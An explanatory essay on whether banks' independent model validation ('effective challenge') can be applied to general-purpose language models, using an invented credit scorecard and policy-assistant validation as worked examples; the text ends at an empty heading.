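# Independent Effective Challenge of General-Purpose Language Models in Banks

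## What effective challenge is and what it assumes about a model

Effective challenge is the practice of having people who did not build a bank's model look for its flaws and get it changed. The term comes from US bank supervision, where a model has long meant a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the amount a trading desk could lose on a bad day. Banks now also use large language models, which produce text and were not trained for any single task. Bankers, supervisors and researchers disagree about whether effective challenge can work on these general-purpose models. Much of the disagreement is about what challengers must know about a model before they can dispute anything specific.

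### Why banks check their models

Every model simplifies. Somebody chose which facts about a borrower to use and which to drop, and whoever lends on the result depends on those choices, usually without seeing them. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers know by its letter number, SR 11-7, the two agencies called the resulting danger model risk: the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

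A model can do damage because it contains an error of theory, data or programming. Even a sound model can do damage if a bank applies it to a product or market it wasn't designed for. In the OCC's announcement of the guidance, an official named Levonian blamed many of the model problems of the preceding years on improper use and weak governance. He compared them to car accidents, most of which are the drivers' fault.

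JPMorgan Chase made a plain error with a model less than a year later. According to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the bank's Chief Investment Office exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed, four days in a row in January 2012. On 30 January the office switched to a new model, and its risk immediately appeared to halve. The bank then discovered that it had not implemented the new model properly and went back to the old one. The trades whose risk the office was measuring lost the bank at least $6.2 billion that year.

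### Incentives, competence and influence

The agencies' guiding principle was effective challenge, which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can find a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about the right changes. They wrote that it depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

A challenger's incentive to object depends on whether they gain from the model's approval. Separating challengers from developers helps, and so does paying them for the quality of their reviews. The Federal Reserve and OCC also explained why a bank cannot leave effective challenge to the managers who use a model. Managers complain mostly when an output hurts them, so a manager whose model makes the portfolio look safer than it is has little reason to object.

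Competence means technical skill and familiarity with the line of business. Greg Kirczenow, who runs AI model risk management at Royal Bank of Canada, told RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research arm, that challengers must be at the same level as the developers and that he has had trouble finding such people. In his experience, someone with a statistics degree still faces a steep learning curve.

Influence is the power to get a bank to act on a finding. It can come from formal authority, rank, or the backing of senior management. The agencies suggested a record of models that the bank changed because of validation as a practical sign of influence. At JPMorgan, an internal group found that staff computed the new value-at-risk figure on error-prone spreadsheets, but the bank used the model anyway.

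Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, say in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that challenge loses its value if any one of the three ingredients is missing. This is almost literally true of influence but a little too strong for incentives. A developer with every reason to approve a model may still find a real fault in it, and SR 11-7 allowed developers to do some of the validation as long as an independent person reviewed it.

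In April 2026 the agencies, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the OCC issued to national banks as *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, defined as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and bring about changes at any point in a model's life. These experts need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to effect change. Expertise and standing are what the 2011 guidance called competence and influence. Independence is narrower than the earlier requirement of incentives, because in 2011 the agencies treated it as one way to get incentives right, alongside pay and culture, which no longer appear. The word "assumptions" no longer appears in the definition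 either, though the agencies still count a model's assumptions among the sources of its risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and exclude generative AI from its scope.

### The validator's three tasks

Most challenge takes place in validation, and both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

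Conceptual soundness means that the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. The validator reads the documentation, asks why the developers chose these variables over others, and checks whether the people in the development data resemble the people the bank will score. A common test is to change an input slightly and watch the output. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), which draws on more than a decade of managing model risk, gives income as an example. A small change in income should not greatly change a customer's creditworthiness unless something else, such as debt, has also changed a lot. Sudjianto and Zhang also want developers to state every assumption and check it against the data. The 2026 guidance is less strict, because the Federal Reserve now accepts that for some models it may be more practical to compare the model with others, or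 to measure how interpretable it is, than to evaluate its theory.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. In back-testing, its best-known form, the validator uses data from a period that the developers did not use and compares each forecast with the outcome at the end of the forecast period. Suppose a bank estimates that a desk will lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, there should be two or three such losses. Ten would be strong evidence against the model, and three in one week would be suspicious even if the yearly total was as expected. Holding back part of the original data for testing is useful but cannot replace back-testing because, as Kirczenow also points out, it only shows that the model works on similar data.

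Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks after approval, because customers, products and markets change. It also involves checking the code and data feeds and counting overrides, which are cases where staff ignore or reverse the model's output. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides tend to improve the results, the model probably needs work. In 2011 the agencies wanted every model reviewed at least once a year, but the 2026 text sets no fixed interval.

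### A scorecard, disputed and changed

Take an invented bank that makes personal loans and wants to know how likely each applicant is to default within twelve months. Its developers collect the loans that the branches made from 2018 to 2020 and fit a logistic regression, the usual basis of a credit scorecard. With p as the probability of default, they get:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 4.08 − 0.012 × credit score + 0.03 × debt ratio

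The debt ratio is the percentage of income that goes to debt repayments. For an applicant with a credit score of 680 and a debt ratio of 30, the right-hand side comes to −3.18, which means a 4.0% chance of default. The bank lends to anyone whose chance of default is below 6%.

In 2023 the bank also starts taking applications through outside brokers, and the developers keep the formula. They assume that two applicants with the same score and debt ratio carry the same risk wherever they apply. The validator doubts this because loan officers in branches talk to applicants and turn some away for reasons that the data doesn't record. Everyone in the development sample had therefore passed a check that the formula does not contain, and a broker who earns a fee on each loan has little reason to make that check.

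The lending department disagrees, and so far each side has only an opinion. So the validator waits until the loans made in 2023 are a year old, then counts the outcomes.

| Loans made in 2023 | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through branches | 6,000 | 180 (3.0%) | 186 (3.1%) |
| Through brokers | 4,000 | 160 (4.0%) | 288 (7.2%) |

If the formula were right and defaults were independent of each other, chance would typically move the broker figure by about 12 in either direction (the square root of 4,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), but the gap is 128. A bad economy does little to explain it, since the branch loans went through the same year and defaulted at almost exactly the predicted rate.

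The validator has the authority to suspend the scorecard for broker applications until the developers fix it, and does so. The developers add a term for broker loans that increases the right-hand side of the formula by 0.62. This raises a 4.0% risk to 7.2%, so the applicant with the score of 680 now falls outside the bank's limit if she comes through a broker. Once the loans of early 2024 are a year old, the validator tests both versions against them. For 2,000 broker loans, the old formula predicts 80 defaults and the new one predicts 144, compared with 139 actual defaults.

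Something similar happened in the US mortgage market, but there the correction came late. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, fitted a default model to subprime loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of them to investors, and applied it to later loans. Among loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted on average. They argue that a lender who plans to sell a loan has little reason to collect information that the buyer cannot verify, so borrowers with the same credit score became worse risks. When they predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before loan sales took off, the average error was about zero. Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation, but about half of the error remained after they allowed for house prices and re-estimated the model as new data came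 in. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its own model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, but only in November 2007, when securities backed by such loans had already been falling for months.

### What the validator had to know

The invented validator won because evidence could settle the dispute, and that took four pieces of information. Together they make up a specification.

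The model had a stated purpose, to predict default within twelve months. If the bank had only wanted to rank applicants from safest to riskiest, 288 defaults instead of 160 might not have counted against the scorecard, since the ranking could still have been right. The model also had a known method, and reviewers could see that its formula had no term for brokers and so treated broker customers like everyone else. The development data were known too, and the doubt first arose because they came only from branches. Finally, the bank could check the predictions for error against whether borrowers defaulted, which the lending department could not dispute.

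Under SR 11-7, developers were expected to begin by clearly stating the model's purpose, explain its mathematics in detail and show that their data suited it. A bank that builds a scorecard produces most of a specification in the process.

### What a language model does, and what a bank builds on it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again, until the answer is complete. After "the branch must keep a copy of the passport for", a model might give "five" a probability of 60% and "six" 20%, and spread the rest over other tokens. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers on different days.

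The probabilities come from training. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, run enormous amounts of text through it, and gradually change the numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Further training on example conversations and graded answers makes the model follow instructions. Nobody enters a rule about passports, so an answer of "five years" comes from patterns in the training text, some of which may reflect another country's rules or rules that have since changed.

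Banks usually build an application on such a model rather than use it directly. For example, a policy assistant answers branch staff's questions from the bank's policy manual. When a clerk types a question, a search program looks for relevant passages in the manual. The application then joins the passages, the question and the bank's standing instructions (answer only from these passages, name the section) into one text, which the model continues. A filter may hold back any answer that names no section. The clerk reads the answers that get through and decides what to do. Other applications act by themselves, and Nagaraj and Lee think this changes the problem, because there is normally time for review between a wrong credit estimate and a loss, while an agent that moves money has already acted by the time anyone reviews it.

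| Part of a specification | Scorecard | General-purpose model | Policy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Predict default within twelve months | Nothing narrower than useful text | Answer staff questions from the manual |
| Known method with its assumptions | One formula | No list of assumptions | Known for search, instructions and filter, but not for the model |
| Known development data | Branch loans, 2018–2020 | Often undisclosed | Manual known, training data often undisclosed |
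| Outcome that shows error | The borrower defaults | No single one | The answer conflicts with the manual |

Building an application gives the model a definite purpose and, in most cases, an outcome that can show whether it was wrong. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that generative models have nearly unbounded inputs and outputs and typically no well-defined correct answer to compare with. The policy assistant's answers, however, can be checked against the manual. People will still disagree about cases where the manual is silent, or where an answer is true but leaves out an exception, so someone at the bank has to decide beforehand whether these count as errors.

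The application restores only part of the method. The bank can document its assumptions that the search finds the right passage and that the manual is up to date, and a validator can challenge either assumption much as the scorecard's validator did. The bank also assumes that the model will stick to the passage. A validator can test this, but no formula shows when it will fail. The development data remain unavailable to the validator.

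### Three obstacles that "black box" runs together

People who call a language model a black box may mean that nobody can specify it, that the bank has not been told how it works, or that it cannot be explained. Each problem has a different remedy.

Disclosure does not help where nobody can specify the model. Even a developer with every parameter and training document could not write down what counts as a wrong answer across all the model's uses, or list its assumptions as one can for the scorecard. Narrowing the model's use helps to a limited extent.

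The developer has some information about the model that it has not given the bank, such as what the training data contained or the model's trained parameters, known as weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) lists weights as something a model's owner may want to keep from an outside evaluator. A contract or a law could require the developer to disclose this information. The problem is older than language models, since vendors of ordinary credit models also withhold code and data.

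A model is unexplainable if nobody can say, in terms a person can follow, why a given input led to a given output. A bank's own credit model can have this problem and neither of the others. If it is a large neural network, the bank may know its purpose, its data and all its parameters and still not know why it turned down a particular applicant. The validator can still count defaults. Kirczenow argued to RBC Borealis that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for testing whether a model is robust or fair, and he seems right about testing. But explainability matters for other purposes. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, as Sudjianto and Zhang note, and the usual tools for explaining a complex model after the fact only approximate it. An explanation can also help a validator decide where to look, which is how the missing broker term was found. A vendor's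 secret scorecard is the reverse case, because the vendor could explain any refusal in a sentence but the bank does not have the formula.

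## The view that a general-purpose model cannot be validated

Some bankers reason that nobody can validate a general-purpose model because nobody can specify one. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, quotes an anonymous head of AI at a large global bank as saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model." "Foundation model" is the industry's usual term for a general-purpose model. The person was discussing Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, which runs on technology from OpenAI, and also thought that banks shouldn't validate Copilot.

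The claim that banks cannot validate a general-purpose model is a logical one, and it would hold even if validation cost nothing. Whether they should validate Copilot is a separate question, which depends on what validation costs and how much harm a bad answer can do.

### The missing specification

The logical argument has four steps:

1. To validate a model is to show that it is fit for a stated purpose, using a measure of error that someone fixed beforehand.
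2. A general-purpose model has no stated purpose narrower than producing useful text.
3. Without a narrower purpose there is no single measure of error, because the same output can be right for one job and wrong for another.
4. So nobody can show that a general-purpose model is fit, and a report that calls it validated certifies something no one has established.

US supervisors would accept the first step of this argument. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in SR 26-2 that effective development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and that outcomes analysis involves assessing a model against its objectives and business use.

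The argument depends mainly on its third step. Suppose a model summarises a bank's rules on copying passports and leaves out an exception for customers under eighteen. The summary is fine for a staff newsletter but wrong as an answer to a clerk serving a sixteen-year-old. Someone who had only the rules and the summary could not tell whether to mark the omission as an error.

A very large test does not solve this problem. A model might be right 98% of the time when it rewrites emails and 80% when it reads loan contracts. On a test of 90% emails and 10% contracts it would score 96.2%, and with the proportions reversed it would score 81.8%. Both scores are correct, but the model has no overall accuracy until somebody specifies the mix of tasks. The scorecard's validator got the mix from the applicants who came through branches and brokers. With a general-purpose model, the bank learns the mix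 only after staff have used the model for a while, and the mix changes whenever they think of a new use.

The argument ends with a warning that a validation report can mislead its readers. A credit officer who sees "validated" next to a model in the bank's inventory will reasonably assume that somebody checked it for her kind of work. If nobody did, she may take less care than she would have with no report.

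Risk.net's article adds that generative models never seem to give the same answer twice, which makes back-testing hard. This objection is weaker because a validator can ask the same question a hundred times and count the wrong answers, much as the scorecard's validator counted defaults without knowing which borrower would default.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 opinion piece, argues instead that traditional validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" for the newer tools because their behaviour and inputs keep changing and staff use them in ways the developers never anticipated. The point about unanticipated uses repeats the earlier one about the missing specification. The points about change apply equally to fraud detection models, which the piece lists among those that banks already govern under the ordinary guidance.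 The piece also contrasts these tools with credit models, whose behaviour it says a bank can fully understand in advance. This overstates what a bank can know about a credit model. The scorecard with the missing broker term was very simple, but its fault appeared only once the broker loans were a year old.

### The cost of reviewing every use

Even a bank that rejected the logical argument would have a practical problem. A scorecard has a development stage at which a validator can step in, but staff invent uses for an assistant as they type. Suppose 20,000 employees have an assistant, and each year one in ten of them finds a new use that could affect a customer or a decision. If each review takes one person three weeks, the bank would need about 130 full-time validators for these reviews alone. Many reviews would end after the employee had finished the task.

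The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, complained about the burden of review before the agencies changed the guidance. In an October 2025 letter to the White House's science and technology office, it said independent review was becoming "increasingly burdensome" as models multiplied. It said that banks unsure how much review a low-risk AI tool needed might delay or abandon it. It also objected that examiners could fault a bank's model governance even when no harmful output had occurred or was likely, while nonbank competitors would typically face scrutiny only for violations of law.

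The association has an obvious interest in cheaper review, and it did not quantify the delays. Still, its request was modest. It asked the agencies to confirm that the lowest-risk models do not necessarily need independent review before deployment. This is an argument about cost, and the association thinks validation works. It called the 2011 guidance an effective foundation for managing model risk, including for AI, and wanted the same principles to cover nonbank lenders.

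Delay can also be dangerous. The American Banker piece gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that quickly finds weaknesses in software. Attackers probably have similar tools and don't wait for a validator's approval, so a bank that holds back its own defensive tools for months may be less safe.

This is a good reason to let urgent tools start early, which the agencies already allow for the models their guidance covers. Under SR 26-2, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it informs the relevant people of the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than record it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. The agencies could have extended both allowances to generative AI. The argument from cost therefore supports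 lighter review for minor uses and later review for urgent ones, but not exempting the technology as a whole.

### Assistants as productivity tools

According to Risk.net, most banks deployed Copilot and other generative applications without validation by classing them as productivity tools rather than models, so they never had to settle whether they could validate Copilot. Under SR 11-7, which was still in force, banks were supposed to validate a model before relying on it for decisions. Risk.net reports that most people in the industry think the banks were right, because they saw validation as a roadblock and did not want to fall behind.

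The label has some merit. No bank validates its word processor, and the agencies exclude simple arithmetic in spreadsheets from their definition of a model. An employee who asks Copilot to shorten an email reads the result before sending it and can judge its quality.

But a spreadsheet can hold more than simple arithmetic. JPMorgan's faulty value-at-risk figure came from spreadsheets, and it mattered because of how the bank used it. An assistant's output matters for the same reason. An analyst might have Copilot summarise a company's accounts and paste the summary into a loan proposal. If the summary leaves out a guarantee that the company has given on another firm's debts, the credit committee could approve a $20 million loan without knowing about it. The committee would make the same mistake whether the bank's inventory listed Copilot as a model, listed it as a tool or left it out.

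Another Risk.net article, *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (2026), reports that banks use generative AI both to write emails and to assess credit risk. The same label is unlikely to suit both uses. A bank that calls an assistant a productivity tool is in effect predicting that staff will use it for tasks like writing emails, and will check its output when they use it for anything else. The prediction may be correct, but a bank that only applies the label has not tested it.

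In its 2021 handbook on model risk, as quoted on the website State of AI, the OCC had already told examiners that risk management should match the risk of the function the AI supports, whether or not the bank classifies the AI as a model. The OCC rescinded that handbook in April 2026, along with the 2011 guidance.

According to Risk.net, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were validating generative models by default before April 2026, including assistants such as Copilot. This shows that a large bank has the resources to attempt validation. It does not refute the logical argument that a general-purpose model cannot be validated, because a bank can carry out a procedure it calls validation on Copilot without establishing that Copilot is fit for everything its staff will use it for.

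### What the US agencies did in April 2026

SR 26-2, which the agencies issued on 17 April 2026, defines a model as any complex quantitative method that uses theory from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into "quantitative estimates". It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it.

The phrase "quantitative estimates" was already in the 2011 definition, and the Consumer Bankers Association had questioned whether generated text fits it. The answer is unclear because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a quantitative estimate, but the bank uses the text. On one reading, the policy assistant falls outside the definition because it produces sentences, but the same general-purpose model would fall inside it if a loan officer asked for an applicant's chance of default as a percentage.

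The agencies left this unresolved. In the guidance's third footnote, they excluded generative AI and agentic AI (applications that act by themselves) from its scope because these models "are novel and rapidly evolving." They wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any "tools, processes, or systems" that the guidance does not cover. They also confirmed that the principles still apply to traditional models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

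The footnote means that the guidance covers a logistic regression that puts an applicant's chance of default at 4%, but not a language model that produces the same number for the same applicant, even though the same loan depends on it.

The agencies' reason was that guidance on a fast-changing technology soon goes out of date, which would be just as true if generative models were easy to validate. They did not write that such models cannot be validated. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a second reason in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). Speaking for herself, she said that supervisors had over time stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and applied it in "unintended ways". She said new technology "may require a different approach", and she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support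 its adoption. She also asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, which suggests she thought some should. In November the OCC (2026) told its examiners that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation.

Generative AI is still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. In another footnote the agencies kept the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that by June examiners had begun asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies on agentic AI, toward stricter treatment.

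The footnote lets a bank set its own controls, but the bank still has to set some. A bank that cites the footnote as proof that validation is impossible has misread it.

### The promised request for information

The agencies also said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". It would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Agencies often use these formal sets of questions to the public before writing guidance.

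The three agencies had apparently not issued the request by early December. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) include no such request up to 2 December. That list covers only one of the three agencies, but the OCC would normally announce a joint request in a bulletin, as it did in September when it sought comment on draft guidance on third-party risk.

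There are therefore no published questions or responses, and the industry's views have to come from other sources, such as the Consumer Bankers Association's letter, which predates the exclusion by six months. This request is easy to confuse with one from March 2021, in which the Federal Reserve (2021) and four other agencies asked how financial institutions used AI for purposes such as fraud prevention and credit underwriting. ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022, so the answers to that earlier request can reveal little about assistants that any employee can use for anything.

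### How far the argument reaches

The missing-specification argument is right that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fit for every use, but it does not follow that nobody can certify it for a particular use. The argument's second step is about the model as its developer sells it, without a specified purpose. A bank can supply that purpose by deciding what the model may be used for.

Banks have long used general methods without validating them for every purpose. Logistic regression, for example, can predict illness as well as default, but a bank's validators check the scorecard that the bank builds with it. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, takes a similar view of generative AI. He told Risk.net that the difficulty of validating foundation models in the traditional sense "is not in dispute", but he still wants banks to validate the applications they build on them.

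The comparison with logistic regression is imperfect. A logistic regression has no coefficients until a bank fits it to its own loans, so a mistake in the fitting affects only that scorecard. A language model is already trained when the bank starts using it. If it tends to drop exceptions when it summarises rules, it may do so in the policy assistant, in loan proposals and in replies to customers. A bank therefore has reason to study the general-purpose model itself, even though it cannot certify it.

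Even if a general-purpose model cannot be certified as fit for every use, a validator can still carry out part of effective challenge by finding errors. Certification would take evidence about every use, but a single case is enough to show that the model fails at something. For example, if the manual requires a branch to keep passport copies for six years and the assistant's answer is five, the validator can tell that the answer is wrong without a complete list of possible errors.

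The argument is strongest when applied to an assistant that a bank gives to all its staff without limiting how they use it. Copilot can draw on an employee's documents and emails, but its purpose is nearly as open as the underlying model's. The AI head is right that no validation report could show that Copilot is fit for use in general.

The fact that nobody can validate the assistant is no evidence that it is safe to use. To justify using it anyway, the bank would also need to show that little depends on what it produces. That may well be true of most of what employees ask it to do. To find out, the bank would have to look at what they ask and where the answers end up, and it could start with the loan proposals.

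## The view that the bank's application can be validated

People who think banks can validate generative AI mostly agree that nobody can write a specification for a general-purpose model. They want the bank to write one for the application instead. The vendor decides how the model computes its next token, but the bank decides who may use the application, which documents it searches, what instructions go with each question and which mistakes are bad enough to stop its use. The bank can write these decisions down, and a validator can dispute each of them.

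Once the bank writes down that the policy assistant tells clerks what the manual requires before they act, a summary of the passport rules that omits the exception for customers under eighteen is clearly a serious error. The bank can also draw a realistic mix of tasks from clerks' past questions. Evidence can then settle disputes about the model, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), of the Italian consultancy Prometeia, come to the same view in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, based on their work validating such systems for financial institutions. They think a bank should approve or reject the whole application, including its documents, search, filters, human steps and computer systems. They treat a model's score on a public test as only one piece of evidence, since even a strong model will give a wrong answer if the search retrieves the wrong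 document.

### Sharma's framework

In March 2026, Krishan Kumar Sharma of Citi published a formal version of this view, *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (Sharma, 2026). It proposes six pillars of governance based on two existing frameworks, one for AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one for internal controls from COSO, a committee sponsored by several accounting and finance associations.

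According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Sharma wants a bank to classify the generative system and each application built on it as models and validate them before deployment. He also wants staff to keep to a library of approved and validated prompts, and he relies heavily on human review of the outputs.

Classification matters because once a bank lists an assistant as a model in its inventory, nobody can skip validating it by calling it a productivity tool.

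The prompt library comes closer to restoring a specification. An analyst who can type anything into Copilot may give it a new use with every request. If she has to pick an approved prompt, such as "List every guarantee in these accounts, with page numbers", a validator can test it beforehand on accounts whose guarantees are already known. A bank with forty approved prompts has, in effect, forty small applications. However, staff lose much of the flexibility that made them want the assistant, and the documents they attach will still vary.

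Sharma's published evidence is thin. He wrote that his advice on classification came from "real-time testing", but he withheld the results as confidential. He did publish a pilot on 100 excerpts from public documents about financial risk, in which structured governance cut the rate of hallucinations, or statements that a model makes up, from 14.2% to 3.1%. The pilot used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so neither rate is a good guide to current models. It also tested the effect of adding controls, not the disputed question of whether an independent validator can find what the developers missed.

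He told Risk.net that validation can't be as exhaustive for generative applications as for models that always give the same output for the same input. In his view, its main benefit is to identify weaknesses that other controls can then address. Marcelo Cruz, who edits the journal that published the framework, wrote in his *Editor's Letter* (2026) that banks are using "good old model risk management" for AI and that this is "clearly insufficient".

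### What a validator would review

Two papers from March 2025 describe the validator's work in more detail. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three tasks of SR 11-7 and adds tests to each. The writers work at Wells Fargo but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

To assess conceptual soundness, they propose that the validator carry out six reviews. The first covers published research on the general-purpose model and the reasons for choosing it. This partly substitutes for checking the model's training data, which they consider "virtually impossible". The others cover the quality of the bank's own data, the prompts and settings, how far each fact in an answer can be traced to a source, fairness, and whether a simpler method would do.

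For outcomes analysis, the validator measures the application's performance and checks whether someone else can reproduce the results. The validator also tests whether slight changes in wording change the answers, whether the application does badly on some groups of inputs, and whether it makes up facts or produces offensive language.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also want the bank to lock the application so that it performs only the approved task. This is very important to the argument because a specification defines the application's purpose, but if staff can easily use it for something else, the validator has tested the wrong use.

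The other paper, *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Breeden, 2025), is hosted on the website of the University of Edinburgh's Credit Research Centre. Its author, Joseph Breeden, heads the Model Risk Managers' International Association and runs Deep Future Analytics. The paper distinguishes applications that retrieve documents from those that rely on what the model learned in training. When an application retrieves a passage, the validator can check the answer against it, which keeps the work close to traditional statistical validation. Breeden wants developers to document how the search chooses and ranks its sources and how reliable those sources are. The validator would then test relevance, accuracy and completeness on a wide range of questions, including ones meant to make the application fail.

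He thinks validation is less reliable without retrieval. The validator would concentrate on whether the model stays stable when users ask strange or hostile questions, and would choose measures that the bank can keep using after launch. The bank would also document its prompts and any extra training it gave the model.

Breeden puts monitoring ahead of validation in both cases, and calls validation on a single date necessary but insufficient. His company sells AI monitoring, so he has an interest in this conclusion. He also overstates the reason for it by describing language models as continuously learning from new data, when the model inside an application normally stays the same until the vendor or the bank replaces it. But the questions and documents change every day, which is enough reason to keep monitoring.

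### The policy assistant's purpose and model

Microsoft's *As AI agents transform work* (2025) describes a real policy assistant that Wells Fargo built for 35,000 bankers in 4,000 branches. It covers 1,700 internal procedures, and the bankers make 75% of their searches through it.

Suppose the invented bank with the scorecard wants a policy assistant for 3,000 branch staff. Its developers submit one to a validator and describe its purpose as helping staff with policy. The validator objects that no answer could fail this standard, since almost any text about policy might help somebody. She also asks whether a clerk may type "Can I open an account for the man in front of me?", which the developers had assumed was allowed.

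They settle on a narrower purpose, which is to tell branch staff what the current manual requires, and in which section, so that they can read it before acting. The bank prohibits decisions about particular customers, legal and tax advice, and any use by customers themselves. The developers had planned to include the call centre, and now restrict access to the branches. (The OCC also put defined purpose and permitted use first in its November framework for examiners.)

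The developers and the validator next disagree about which model to use. The developers chose the one with the highest score on a public test of financial knowledge. The validator thinks such knowledge is partly irrelevant, because the bank needs a model that follows the manual even when its training suggests something else. She writes fifty false passages, in which six years becomes nine or a $10,000 limit becomes $7,000, and asks two models about them. The developers' choice gives the altered figure 43 times out of 50 and otherwise answers from its training. A smaller model gives the altered figure 49 times, so the bank switches to it. The test lets the validator learn something about the effect of the training data without seeing the data.

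### Documents and instructions

The developers cut the manual into pieces of about 300 words for the search program. They assumed that one piece would usually contain a whole rule, but the validator doubts this. Payzun and colleagues advise testing the search separately from the answers, because a mistake in the search affects every later step. Policy experts therefore mark every section that a clerk would need for each of 200 questions.

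The search finds everything needed for 168 of the questions, or 84%. For 21 of the other 32, it finds the rule but misses an exception on a later page. The validator also discovers that the search still covers an edition of the manual that the bank replaced two years ago. The developers delete the old edition and store each rule together with its exceptions. The search then finds everything needed for 190 of 200 new questions.

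The standing instructions tell the model to answer from the passages, name the section and be brief. The validator suspects that the demand for brevity makes the model more likely to leave out exceptions. She also points out that the instructions don't cover questions that omit a relevant fact. For example, a clerk may ask how to copy a customer's passport without mentioning that the customer is sixteen.

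A similar problem came up in a real validation. *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (Iglesias, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at NatWest tested a customer chatbot on simulated customers, which the team created by giving a language model transcripts of real conversations. The chatbot performed about equally well with angry, anxious and panicked customers. It failed to classify the case more often with confused customers, because those customers gave it too little information.

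The invented bank's developers remove the instruction to be brief and tell the model to ask for any missing fact. The validator then tries misspelled questions and puts the retrieved passages in a different order, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest. The misspellings do no harm, but the new order changes the substance of a few answers, so the developers make the system always supply the passages in the same order.

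### Test questions, limits and a simpler alternative

The developers made 400 test questions by turning sentences from the manual into questions. The validator rejects them because they use the manual's wording, which makes the right passage too easy to find. She asks policy staff who had no part in the project to write 600 questions based on clerks' calls to the policy helpline, including some that the manual doesn't answer. Two experts separately write the correct answer to each. Where they disagree, the manual is often ambiguous, and the policy department rewrites eleven sections before the main test starts.

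Experts also have to decide what to grade. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that talks to bank customers. Over three rounds of testing, experts graded it on ten qualities, including factual accuracy, compliance and empathy. Empathy matters to someone who has just lost money, but experts would have little reason to grade it in an application that answers a clerk's question about photocopies.

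The developers propose one limit for the policy assistant, that at least 90% of its answers must be correct. The validator objects that this would allow 30 errors in 300 questions, and all 30 could be dangerous. Payzun and colleagues recommend that a bank define correct, incomplete and unsafe answers before it chooses any measure. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) adds that a bank should state what will happen if a limit is breached. The bank agrees to set separate limits for four kinds of error, and to keep the assistant out of the branches if it exceeds any of them.

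The developers and the validator disagree about answers in which every sentence is true but an exception is left out. The developers want to count these answers as correct. The head of branches sides with the validator, because a clerk who isn't told about the exception will break the rule just as surely as one who gets a false answer.

The validator also asks whether the bank needs a language model at all. *Responsible Innovation* (Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani, 2025) recommends simpler, rule-based tools for tasks that don't require interpreting language in context, and suggests a combination for tasks that involve both kinds of work. The bank already has a search page that displays the manual's text, so one group of clerks answers 100 questions with it while another group uses the assistant.

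The clerks with the assistant get 93 right and those with the search page get 88. That difference could be luck, but the first group also finishes in less than half the time. On the 40 questions that ask for a single figure, such as a retention period, the clerks with the search page do just as well, with 39 right against 38. The developers therefore change the application to answer such questions with the manual's table instead of text from the model. A clerk who asks how long to keep a passport copy now sees the manual's figure of six years.

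### Findings and conditions

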